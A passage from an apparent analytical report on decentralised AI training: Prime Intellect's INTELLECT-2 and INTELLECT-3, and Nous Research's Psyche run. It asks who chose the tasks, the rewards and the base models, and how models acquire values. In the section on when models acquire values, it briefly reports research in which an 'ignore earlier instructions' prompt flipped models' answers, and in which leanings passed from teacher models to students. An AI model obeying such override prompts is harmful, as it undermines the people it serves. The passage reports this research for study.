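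Prime Intellect soon narrowed the first gap. In June 2025 it launched *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), a project to generate training data on contributed GPUs, with a second version of TOPLOC. This version makes the random choices reproducible, so validators can estimate whether a machine picked each word as it should have. In the same announcement, the company promised "no waitlist, no permission required". Machines could now join more easily but had less room to deviate, as one would expect if the tighter check is what makes open entry safe.

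The administration of INTELLECT-2 was also less distributed than its computing. Every component of the protocol except the workers and the ledger ran in one cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues state in the technical report that the centralised orchestrator and discovery service created possible single points of failure and required a degree of trust that may not suit a more permissionless system. They planned to replace the discovery service with a peer-to-peer network in which machines find one another. That would make the system harder to shut down, but someone would still have to supply the problems and the scoring program. Prime Intellect archived the protocol's public code on 27 January 2026, so development there has stopped.

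When INTELLECT-2 launched, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that good models trained this way might bring a new type of player into AI, "loose federations of organizations" that pool their computing power. INTELLECT-2 did pool computing power, but it was hardly a federation, because the members of a federation usually decide some things together.

### The problems and who selected them

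Prime Intellect's problem set contained 285,000 tasks, of which 259,000 were mathematics and 26,000 were programming challenges in Python. The mathematics tasks came from two public collections, NuminaMath-1.5 and DeepScaleR, and the programming tasks came from an earlier Prime Intellect project, SYNTHETIC-1. Every task had an answer that a program could check.

The team then filtered the tasks by difficulty. In a trial with a smaller model, rewards barely rose in training on the unfiltered mathematics problems, but rose clearly once the team kept only problems that the model solved in one to four out of eight attempts. A model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, because reinforcement learning works by comparing better answers with worse ones. The cut-off for INTELLECT-2 itself was apparently looser. According to the launch post, the team kept problems with a solve rate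 of 75% or lower.

Attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B defined "difficult". The Chinese company DeepSeek had made this model by training one of Alibaba's models on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. As with INTELLECT-1's web pages, another company's model helped select the training data.

Outsiders had one route for proposing tasks. In February 2025, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025) announced a collection of 1.4 million tasks and GENESYS, a library of programs that score answers. The company invited people to add tasks and scoring programs, either through the public code or by contacting the team on the chat service Discord. This invitation is far more useful than a request for GPUs, because whoever writes a task and its scoring program decides what counts as a good answer. The company also promised that communities would one day pool resources for the "collective creation, ownership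 and directing of intelligence".

The company still made the selection. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) lists five types of task, and all of them came from existing datasets or from the team's own generators:

| Type of task | Number | How answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 777,000 | comparison with the known result |
| Questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 313,000 | a language model compared them with the most upvoted answer |
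| Programming challenges | 144,000 | tests run on the code |
| Changes to real software | 70,000 | a language model compared them with the actual change |
| Predicting the output of a program | 61,000 | exact match |

The StackExchange questions are the only part of the collection in which a crowd's votes helped define a good answer, and the voters were users of those sites, not the suppliers of GPUs. A language model had also removed questions that asked for opinions. This makes sense for reliable scoring, but it excludes the questions on which contributors would be most likely to disagree. INTELLECT-2 took only programming tasks from the collection, so the StackExchange votes did not affect its rewards.

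At least one outsider used the invitation. In the SYNTHETIC-2 announcement, a month after INTELLECT-2 came out, Prime Intellect thanked a contributor called rasdani for adding RL environments to its training software. The company later gave outsiders a broader way to contribute through its Environments Hub, although it also published a list there of the tasks it wanted.

### A reward for being right and for being on time

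INTELLECT-2 had two aims. The model was to get better at mathematics and programming, and users were to be able to tell it how long to think. Each prompt therefore included a sentence asking the model to think for a certain number of tokens. In the main run the number was 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 or 10,000. The reward combined the two aims:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.0003 \times \left| l_{\text{target}} - l_{\text{answer}} \right|$$

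Here the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the lengths are in tokens. A program that passed only some of its tests also got 0. The team gave no partial credit because a model could earn it by memorising the public tests.

A correct answer that misses its target by 2,000 tokens loses 0.6 and scores 0.4. The penalty cancels the whole reward at 1 ÷ 0.0003, or about 3,333 tokens:

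| Answer | Distance from target length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 0 | 1.0 |
| correct | 2,000 tokens | 0.4 |
| wrong | 0 | 0 |
| correct | 4,000 tokens | −0.2 |
| wrong | 2,000 tokens | −0.6 |

A correct answer more than about 3,333 tokens off target thus scored below a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Suppose a hard problem needed 8,000 tokens of thought and the prompt allowed 2,000. Solving it would have earned 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, while a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens would have earned 0. Prime Intellect wanted a model that was cheaper to run, and it chose how much correctness to trade for that when it set the penalty at 0.0003 per token. Somebody who cared only about correct answers would have set the penalty to zero, so the objective contained a value judgement even though every task was mathematics or code.

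Contributors' hardware also had a minor influence through the length targets. At launch the team said it assigned short targets to machines with less memory and power, and long ones to stronger machines, so that all would finish at about the same time. An owner's choice of GPU could therefore affect the length of the model's reasoning on that machine, but not the problems it was given.

### The training settings

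The training method was a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek had used for its R1 model. For each problem, the model wrote a group of 16 answers. An answer that scored better than the rest of its group got a positive "advantage". The update made the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Each round used 256 problems and therefore 4,096 answers, which the cluster processed in eight updates of 512.

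When all the answers to a problem earned the same reward, there was nothing to compare, so the team dropped those answers and requested more until it had a full batch. A contributor's honest work could therefore pass every check without affecting the model.

Much of the team's effort went into keeping the training stable. GRPO calculates the ratio ρ between the probability that the updated model gives a token and the probability that the older version gave it. The standard method limits this ratio in most cases but not when it is large and the advantage Â is negative. Jaghouar and colleagues added a cap, δ:

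$$\min\Big(\min(\rho,\delta)\,\hat{A},\;\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\Big), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.2,\;\; \delta = 4.$$

"Clip" means that any ratio below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and any above 1.2 counts as 1.2. If a token in a bad answer has an advantage of −1 and has become 100 times more likely, it would add −100 to the total without the separate cap of 4 on the ratio, and would outweigh everything else in the batch. The cap reduces its contribution to −4.

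The other settings were cautious too. The team used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, limited the overall size of each update, and added a small penalty to discourage the model from drifting from a reference version, which in this kind of training is normally the starting model. Even so, the larger models in the team's trials became unstable after a while, and some collapsed.

The five decisions are not equally suited to a vote. Only a narrow range of values for settings such as δ appears to work at all, and finding it takes experiments and experience, so a ballot among GPU owners on these would be pointless. The list of problems and the penalty for a late answer are better suited to one, because training would have succeeded with many choices, and those choices would have produced models with different priorities.

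### Results

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-2 with its starting model on five tests:

| Test | What it covers | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | competition mathematics, 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME25 | competition mathematics, 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

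The gains are small. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one extra problem solved. The model improved considerably on its training tasks, but little of this carried over. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) explains that QwQ had already undergone so much reinforcement learning that further general improvement was difficult, and suggests better starting models, such as Qwen3, or better data and environments.

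The model got worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing a certain number of words or using a certain format. Jaghouar and colleagues think this is probably because they trained only on mathematics and code. If so, their choice of tasks made the model slightly worse at following instructions, which none of the tasks covered.

The second aim failed because the model never learned to keep to its budget. The length penalties fell during training, but much more slowly than in trials with smaller models. The team isn't sure why, but the run may have been too short or the penalty weight of 0.0003 too low. In the model card, Jaghouar and colleagues advise users to ask for 10,000 tokens every time and say that other lengths make little difference.

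Prime Intellect released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and published the tasks and the training code. Contributors got the same terms as everyone else, as they had with INTELLECT-1.

### Most of the computing, none of the decisions

Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the weights, though the technical report elsewhere gives a ratio of about four to one. Contributors' machines did most of the writing, so they probably supplied around 80% of the computing in the main runs. But Prime Intellect chose the starting model, the tasks, the reward, the settings and the licence.

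The company expects the proportion to rise. As tasks get harder, a model needs more attempts for each success, and attempts are the part that outside machines can do. The weight updates would then be a shrinking share of the total, but whoever runs the training cluster would still control all of them.

The contributors were also few. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 of them, mostly by online names, and two of the names, samsja19 and jackminong, appear to belong to Sami Jaghouar and Jack Min Ong, who co-wrote the report. Eight of the 18 had also supplied GPUs for SYNTHETIC-1. Anyone could join, but those who did were largely repeat contributors and staff, so the run was only a modest test of whether the checks would work with many unknown contributors.

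### What Alibaba had already settled

The choice of QwQ-32B as the starting model probably shaped INTELLECT-2's values more than any other decision. Alibaba had pretrained the underlying model, Qwen 2.5, and then trained it to reason. Before the first contributor joined, the model already had habits in how it talks about politics and religion, which requests it refuses, and how it addresses a user. Prime Intellect then trained it only on problems with checkable answers, and the reward did not depend on any of these habits.

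The available evidence suggests that most of them survived. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a political leaning could outlast a final round of reinforcement learning but not a second round of fine-tuning on examples, and INTELLECT-2 had no second round of fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* likewise traced a model's values mainly to its fine-tuning examples. Both studies used training data that dealt directly with values, and training on mathematics problems is even less likely to change a model's views.

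The very low learning rate, the limits on each update and the penalty for drifting also keep a model close to where it started. The small changes in the test scores are consistent with this.

The drop on IFEval suggests that training on a narrow set of tasks can have side effects elsewhere, and a model's values could shift by accident in the same way. None of the five tests would have shown such a shift. Since the weights of both models are public, anyone could compare QwQ's and INTELLECT-2's answers to the same survey questions.

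The team's trials also suggest that a starting model can limit what later coordinators can do. QwQ was less stable in training than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although both descend from Qwen 2.5. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that QwQ's earlier reinforcement learning was responsible, and that each round may make a model harder to retrain. If they are right, a group that took over such a model would have less room than Alibaba had to change its character through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on examples might work better. Prime Intellect suggested Qwen3 as a better starting model, but Alibaba made that one too, so using it would have kept the same company's choices in place.

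## INTELLECT-3: a model trained on one rented or owned cluster

INTELLECT-3 is a reasoning model with 106 billion parameters that Prime Intellect released in November 2025. The company did all the training on 512 H200 GPUs in 64 connected machines, over about two months including trial runs. It did not use the open network it had built for INTELLECT-2, and no outside contributors supplied compute.

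The absence of outside contributors made little difference to who decided what, since Prime Intellect had made nearly all the decisions in its distributed reinforcement learning too. The starting model mattered more, because INTELLECT-2 began from a finished assistant and INTELLECT-3 from a base model. Prime Intellect therefore also had to choose the fine-tuning examples, which seem to shape a model's values more than any other part of post-training.

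### The cluster and its unnamed supplier

The cluster's machines were connected by links of 400 gigabits per second, 100 times the best speed between INTELLECT-1's sites. If it ran around the clock for two months, the cluster would have provided about 740,000 GPU-hours. INTELLECT-1's contributors could have provided at most 113,000 GPU-hours in 42 days, on an older type of GPU.

In the technical report, *INTELLECT-3*, Prime Intellect describes the cluster's network, storage and monitoring in detail but does not say who owns the cluster. In the launch post, *INTELLECT-3*, it thanks the cloud companies Parasail and Nebius, but only for serving the finished model to users. Prime Intellect rents out GPU clusters, so it may have used its own machines or somebody else's.

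Neither document gives a reason for leaving distributed training, but possible reasons include the model's hardware requirements and the time needed to download its weights. According to the model card, *INTELLECT-3*, running the model at its normal precision takes two H200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs. A machine with four gaming cards had been enough for INTELLECT-2. The weights had also grown from 62 gigabytes to about 212. At INTELLECT-2's download speed, an outside machine would have needed about 48 minutes to fetch each new version, while the cluster finished a training step every 25 minutes.

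The 25-minute step time depended on a technique that suits a single cluster. Whenever new weights were ready, the machines generating answers paused mid-answer, loaded the weights and continued from where they had stopped. Without this, a step took more than twice as long.

Outside contributors could still have helped. Of the 60 nodes used for reinforcement learning, 44 only generated answers, the work contributors had done for INTELLECT-2. Volunteers did not seem scarce either. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that more than 1,250 GPUs joined that data-generation project within three days, and that the company split a model too large for one node across several contributors' machines.

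A commercial motive is at least as plausible. The launch post presents INTELLECT-3 as built with the same software and infrastructure the company offers its customers, and most customers want a fast cluster rather than a network of computers owned by strangers.

### Z.ai's base model

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The base is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 12 billion of 106 billion. Z.ai had chosen the pretraining text, so INTELLECT-3 began with whatever biases the base model had learned from it.

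Z.ai's pretraining also narrowed Prime Intellect's choice of optimizer, the method that turns gradients into weight updates. Z.ai had used Muon, and earlier research had found that models pretrained with Muon do best if later training uses it too. Prime Intellect therefore adapted Muon to run across many machines.

### Fine-tuning on another model's answers

Fine-tuning had two stages, the first for general conversation and reasoning, and the second for tool use and long tasks.

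| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 million | 78.1 billion | 1 and 2 |
| Code | 1.9 million | 94.3 billion | 1 and 2 |
| Science | 310,000 | 32 billion | 1 and 2 |
| Tool use | 800,000 | 3.8 billion | 1 and 2 |
| General chat | 952,000 | 8.4 billion | 1 and 2 |
| Following instructions | 54,000 | 0.4 billion | 1 and 2 |
| SWE-Swiss (software repair) | 10,300 | 0.7 billion | 2 |
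| Toucan (tool use) | 116,000 | 0.7 billion | 2 |
| Examples from RL environments | 38,400 | 1.9 billion | 2 |

NVIDIA published the first four datasets, and a group called a-m-team published the chat and instruction examples. Both collections contain reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Prime Intellect used the same model to generate the examples from RL environments. Prime Intellect chose the fine-tuning data, but a DeepSeek model generated much of it.

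In the first stage, Prime Intellect kept the datasets' natural proportions. Chat and instructions therefore made up about a sixth of the examples but only 4% of the tokens, because worked mathematics and code examples are much longer. That 4% contains most of the material on how to talk to people. Its share depended on how much data each publisher had produced, though Prime Intellect could have changed it.

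The proportions of the datasets in the second stage are unclear. The stage lasted 800 steps and made two passes over its data. At the first stage's 33 million tokens per step, that is about 26 billion tokens, far too few for two passes over everything in the table, so the team presumably sampled from the larger datasets. The team also reports a learning rate a thousand times lower than in the first stage. If that isn't a misprint, the second stage probably changed the model much less than the first did.

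By design, INTELLECT-3 always reasons before it answers, and users cannot set how long it reasons. INTELLECT-2 was meant to give users that control, but the attempt failed.

### Seven environments, all from the company's account

The reinforcement learning covered six domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Main source of the problems | What earned a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | four public collections | the known answer |
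| Code | 8,600 | SYNTHETIC-2 | passing up to 15 tests |
| Science | 29,300 | MegaScience | the known answer |
| Logic | 11,600 | SynLogic | solving a puzzle or game |
| Web research | 2,200 | Z.ai's DeepDive | a correct final answer |
| Software engineering | not stated | public collections of software faults | fixing the fault, as shown by the project's tests |

Software engineering had two environments and the other domains had one each. All seven are listed under Prime Intellect's account on the Environments Hub, the company's public registry of RL environments. The account shows only who published an environment. Some outsiders may have helped write the code, since the company pays them for environments through a residency and a bounty programme.

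Most of the problems, by contrast, came from research groups and other companies that had published them. Prime Intellect selected, filtered and repackaged them. Z.ai thus influenced the model in two ways, through its pretraining and through the questions used for web research.

The code tasks are INTELLECT-3's closest link to people who contributed computing power. Many of them come from SYNTHETIC-2, for which contributors' machines generated four million reasoning traces. But Prime Intellect assembled the tasks itself, and the reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1-0528. Reinforcement learning needs only the problems and their tests, so this stage may not have used the contributors' output at all.

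The team used other models to help choose training problems. For mathematics, code, science and logic, small Qwen models from Alibaba attempted each problem 8 or 16 times, and the team removed problems that the models solved too often. During training, the software sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools and stopped using any that INTELLECT-3 solved every time. It also discarded sets of answers that were all correct or all wrong.

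These filters set the difficulty, but Prime Intellect still had to decide how much mathematics the model should get compared with web research. It says it "carefully tuned" the mix to balance performance across domains. It doesn't publish the proportions, so even a reader with all seven environments could not reconstruct its priorities exactly.

The team made further choices in the reward rules. The mathematics checker sometimes marked correct answers wrong, so a language model reviewed every rejection. The web-research environment had an optional penalty for repetitive searches, which the team set to zero. Like INTELLECT-2's length penalty, this setting determined how much the reward depended on efficiency as well as correctness.

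### Publishing an environment and getting it used

An environment on the Hub is a small software package containing a list of tasks, a procedure for letting a model attempt them, and a rubric, which is a set of weighted scoring functions. The author could, for instance, give 0.8 of the reward for a correct diagnosis and 0.2 for telling the patient about uncertainty.

The Hub makes it much easier for outsiders to contribute environments. In many training systems, environments are part of the main program, and an outsider has to understand the whole program to add one. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) describes the Hub as open to anyone, and an author can test a package separately and publish it there. A coordinator can then add the package to a run by name without changing the training software.

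Publishing on the Hub gave outsiders a way to propose environments, which contributors of GPUs never had, but Prime Intellect chose which ones to include in the run. When INTELLECT-3 came out, the Hub had more than 500 environments, on subjects as varied as theorem proving, law and tax, and Prime Intellect used seven. Outsiders had no means of getting an environment into the run, such as a quota or a vote, and the company did not have to explain why it left one out.

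Admitting every published environment package would be a bad rule, because an environment with a faulty scoring program teaches a model to exploit the fault. The team tested its web-research environment on a small model before the main run. But quality control doesn't require a single company to make the final decision. Prime Intellect said its next step was to train on a much broader set of community environments, which would still have left the company choosing among them.

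### The main settings

Each step used 256 problems with 16 answers each, and an answer could run to about 65,000 tokens. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶. As in INTELLECT-2, an answer's advantage depended on the rest of its group. Here it was the answer's score S minus the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = S_i - \text{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_{16})$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean score is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25.

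Generation and training ran on separate machines with different software, which could assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This had crashed runs after several days. The team therefore calculated, for every token, the ratio k between the training program's probability and the generating program's, and weighted the token by

$$M(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \le k \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

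A token with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.30 has a ratio of 1.2 and counts slightly more than usual. One with 0.12 and 0.02 has a ratio of 6, so INTELLECT-3's method drops it from the update, whereas INTELLECT-2's method capped some large ratios. Contributors' assorted GPUs would probably have made such mismatches more common, which may be another reason to prefer identical machines.

The published formula contains no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which INTELLECT-2 had.

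### Results and release terms

Z.ai had trained its own assistant, GLM-4.5-Air, from the same base model, so the scores compare two companies' post-training:

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Prime Intellect ran these tests itself. INTELLECT-3 was a strong model for its size in late 2025, judging by the results, and its scores were still rising when training stopped. None of the published tests covers moral or political questions or measures which requests the model refuses.

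The company released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It released the software and environments under MIT or Apache 2.0 terms. Outsiders could therefore replace any of the seven environments, train the model further and publish the result.

### When a model acquires its values

Prime Intellect stated no aim for INTELLECT-3's values, but training can produce values that nobody asked for. *Value Drifts* provides the most detailed evidence on when this happens. The researchers wrote 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and asked them the questions repeatedly during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and two of the researchers agreed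 with it on 92% of a sample of 100.

They compared two popular fine-tuning datasets, neither intended to teach values. WildChat consists of real conversations with an OpenAI model, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. On immigration, fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by one point and that of a supportive answer by 15 points.

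Preference training then changed the model's stances less, though by more than the researchers' word "minimal" suggests. With one standard dataset, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 1 to 27 points, depending on the training method. The researchers also built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers took opposite sides. With this dataset, DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers, made a stance the model already held much stronger, by 53 points in one case, but moved the model only partway towards a stance it had rarely taken. A method with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model hardly moved it, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

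*Value Drifts* does not separate the effect of pretraining or test reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and both stages matter for INTELLECT-3.

A team at Google DeepMind came closer to a full comparison in 2026. It fine-tuned the pretrained versions of two Gemini models and compared them with the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned and finished versions behaved remarkably alike in tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals, harmful answers, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 real user prompts. The team concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but warned against assuming the same of other model families. The tests also measured conduct more than opinions.

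Fine-tuning may nevertheless be harder to control than it seems. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that removing examples with an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. A coordinator or a committee of contributors could inspect every example and still end up with a model that has traits they didn't expect.

Liu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, but they rewarded survey answers, so their results are weak evidence about rewards for mathematics. Two of their other findings are more relevant. Models that reasoned before answering largely stopped exaggerating the imbalance of opinions in their training data, although their answers still reflected it. Early training also affected how easily a prompt could change a model's answers. When a prompt told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer, those that had been neutral after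 both training stages switched on 58% of questions, compared with 2% for models that had leaned Republican throughout and 14% for those that had leaned Democratic throughout.

Their experiment on copying is the most worrying for a model like INTELLECT-3. They gave Llama "teacher" models a strong leaning on party, education or religion, and had them answer 5,000 questions each from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller "student" models on those answers alone. The students moved towards their teacher's leaning in every combination, even when the answers were about mathematics or the student came from another model family. The researchers had made the teachers unusually one-sided, so an ordinary teacher would presumably pass on less.

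### Where INTELLECT-3's values probably came from

These results suggest that INTELLECT-3's values came mainly from its fine-tuning data and Z.ai's pretraining. The million or so chat and instruction examples are the most likely source of its stances and tone. The mathematics and code examples may also have contributed, because DeepSeek's model wrote the reasoning in those too. Prime Intellect decided which examples to use but probably did not decide, topic by topic, what the model should think.

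The effect of the reinforcement learning is harder to guess. Its tasks did not reward opinions, and the Gemini comparison suggests that this stage can leave a model's character mostly intact. But the published objective lacked the penalty that kept models from changing much in *Value Drifts*, and long training on software and web tasks could unintentionally change habits such as caution or persistence.

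Nobody appears to have checked this, though it would be fairly easy to put the same value questions to INTELLECT-3, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose weights are all public. If INTELLECT-3 answered more like DeepSeek-R1-0528 than like GLM-4.5-Air, which shares its base model, the training examples taken from DeepSeek's model would be the natural explanation.

If Prime Intellect had let GPU owners vote on the seven environments, they would have influenced what INTELLECT-3 is good at. A vote on the chat examples, which made up 4% of the fine-tuning text, would probably have had more effect on the model's values.

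### Prime Intellect's business in 2026

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* describes a later model, made by training INTELLECT-3 further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, software engineering and agent tasks, and released on the same terms. As of December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced an INTELLECT-4 or another training run on contributors' GPUs.

Prime Intellect has shifted its attention to customers who want to train their own models. In February it launched Lab, a service that combines the Environments Hub with training on the company's machines, and in May it opened Lab to everyone. *Releasing Lab* (2026) describes the division of labour: "You bring the task. Lab handles the training stack." By October, the company was also testing a version that lets customers update all of a model's original weights.

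Investors supported the change of direction. In July the company raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). The investors included NVIDIA's venture fund, Intel Capital and Dell Technologies Capital. In the announcement, published by Intel Capital, Prime Intellect argues that pretraining concentrated AI in a few laboratories and that reinforcement learning lets other companies take control of their own models. It is now pitching to companies that would each have their own model, whereas INTELLECT-1's announcement had invited anyone to contribute to a shared one.

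In August the company also released Prime Agent, an open-source agent for programming and research. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 copies of an AI agent rewrote the program in two weeks. The copies ran on GLM-5.3, a newer model in Z.ai's series, so Prime Intellect still relied on Z.ai's models a year after INTELLECT-3.

### Who sets the objective when a customer trains

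On this platform, the customer is the coordinator. Prime Intellect's homepage, *Own Your Intelligence*, promises customers that they decide "what trains" and what goes into service. They pick an open model, define the rewards, and either bring their own tasks or take some from the Hub, which now has more than 2,500 community environments. They can keep the finished model private. Prime Intellect supplies the GPUs and the training program, and influences the result mainly through the program's default settings and the choice of supported models.

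The examples on the homepage are narrow and commercial. Ramp, a financial software company, trained a model to find information in spreadsheets and judged it by speed and accuracy. Zapier, which connects office programs, built 600 tasks for training agents to work across them. Prime Intellect supplies the platform and, with NVIDIA, also built 2,500 business tasks for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, then trained the model on them for about 11 hours using 128 GPUs.

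Prime Intellect uses the name Model Factory for what is meant to be a continuous cycle of training, deploying and improving a model. The platform records the requests that a customer's model receives, and the customer looks for failures, builds environments from them and trains the next version. The model's users thus provide much of the raw material for its training, but the customer decides which of their complaints count as failures and what a better answer would be. These users are in much the same position as INTELLECT-2's GPU owners, because the training depends on what they supply but someone else writes the reward.

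People who own GPUs can still supply Prime Intellect's business. A customer with a reserved cluster can rent out idle machines through its network and take them back when needed. The payment is clearer than anything INTELLECT-1's donors received, but renting out a GPU doesn't give its owner a say in what the renter trains on it.

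## Psyche's coordinator contract and the Consilience 40B run

In May 2025, the month INTELLECT-2 came out, Nous Research began pretraining a language model called Consilience over the internet. It planned to train 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, four times as many parameters and twenty times as many tokens as INTELLECT-1. At launch, Nous Research called the run the largest pretraining over the internet so far.

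In INTELLECT-2, a server controlled by Prime Intellect admitted the machines and handed out the work. For Consilience, Nous Research used the coordinator contract instead, a program on the Solana blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers store and update together, so no single operator can quietly rewrite it. A program on the ledger runs according to its code, and anyone can look up what it has done. But the contract can only enforce the configuration it is given, and Nous Research supplied the configuration for Consilience.

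### The parts of Psyche

The coordinator contract keeps the list of participants and a description of the run, moves the run from phase to phase, and supplies the random numbers that determine which machine does what. Nous Research's documents call this program "the coordinator". The contract doesn't contain the model, which is far too large to store on a blockchain.

The clients are the nodes that do the training. Each client has a full copy of the model, computes an update from its share of the text, sends the update to the other clients and applies everyone's updates to its own copy. Some clients also act as witnesses and record whose updates arrived. In the full design, clients would also recompute one another's work.

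The data provider supplies the training text. It can be a server that all clients download from, or each client can keep its own copy.

Clients send their updates to each other. The networking software connects them directly in about 90% of cases and uses a relay for the rest. Psyche therefore has no equivalent of INTELLECT-2's training cluster, which was the only place where the weights changed. Because Nous Research distributed more of the training system than Prime Intellect did, Psyche is the better test of whether distributing the system also distributes control.

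### How DisTrO shrinks the updates

DiLoCo saves bandwidth by having machines communicate rarely. With DisTrO, they communicate after every step but send very little. Each client keeps a running average of its past gradients, called momentum, and compresses it much as JPEG compresses a photograph. A mathematical transform rewrites the momentum as a sum of waves, and the client sends only the strongest ones. JPEG favours slow, smooth waves, whereas DisTrO picks the strongest wherever they occur, because always discarding the same kind would bias the training. Psyche can also leave out the size of each wave and send just its position and a plus or minus sign, which cuts the data by more than two-thirds. The clients reverse the transform to get an approximate update, Q, and all apply it to their weights w with step size η:

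$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, Q_t$$

Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* puts the total reduction in data sent at 1,000 to 10,000 times. An uncompressed gradient for a model of Consilience's size is about 80 gigabytes, which would take nearly 11 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Reduced a thousandfold, it would take less than a second. Clients also start the next step while the previous step's results are still arriving, so an update reaches the weights two steps after the clients compute it.

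The pluses and minuses depend on the text, the weights and the training program, not on the machine owner's opinions, and the same is true of the differences that DiLoCo workers send.

### One epoch from start to finish

Psyche divides a run into epochs, which are blocks of, for example, 500 training steps. Machines join and leave between epochs, so an owner with a better-paid use for the GPUs can withdraw at fairly short notice. An epoch goes like this:

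1. **Waiting for members.** The contract waits until a minimum number of clients have connected.
2. **Warm-up.** The clients download the current model, either from Hugging Face or from each other, and load it. If too many disconnect, the run goes back to waiting.
3. **Training.** The contract publishes a random seed, which determines the text that each client trains on. The clients compute their updates and share them.
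4. **Witnessing.** A few clients, chosen at random, send the contract a compressed record of whose updates they received.
5. **Next step or stop.** Training continues with the next step unless the epoch is complete, too few clients remain or too few witnesses have reported.
6. **Cooldown.** Some of the clients save the model, upload this checkpoint to Hugging Face and give the contract its address. The run then returns to waiting.

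In Psyche, a cooldown is a pause to save the model, unlike the cool-down at the end of INTELLECT-1, which was a period of training on different text.

The seed has the same effect as the one in INTELLECT-2. A machine's owner cannot ask to train only on poetry or to avoid a particular language, and Nous Research does not decide which machine gets which part of the text. But Nous Research chose all the text, and the seed spreads that mix evenly across the machines.

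### What the witnesses can confirm

Witnesses record the updates they receive in a Bloom filter, a compact way to store which items belong to a set. The filter starts as a row of zeros. When an update arrives, the witness applies several formulas to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and changes the digits at those positions to 1. To check later whether an update arrived, a program calculates its positions again. If any of them holds a 0, the update never arrived. If all hold a 1, it almost certainly did, though other updates may have set the same digits.

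Nous Research accepts these occasional false positives because the filter takes little bandwidth or storage. The more important limitation is that a Bloom filter shows only that an update arrived, not whether the client trained on the right text or did the arithmetic correctly.

Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency investment firm, describes a second safeguard, in which each client publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of its update. Galaxy says the hash proves that the client did the work correctly, but a hash alone shows only that nobody has altered the update since the client published the hash. A client can also publish a valid hash of a bad update.

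The contract also depends on clients to detect crashed machines. A client that receives nothing from another client reports it. After enough reports, the contract removes the unresponsive client from the run, and other clients train on the text it missed.

Clients' reports on whether a machine is responding are the nearest thing to a vote in Psyche, because the outcome depends on how many clients agree and takes effect without action by Nous Research. But software generates these reports, and they cover only whether a machine is responding. The same mechanism could in principle count owners' answers to a question about the training data, if somebody wrote a contract to collect them.

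### Verification was unsolved, so entry was closed

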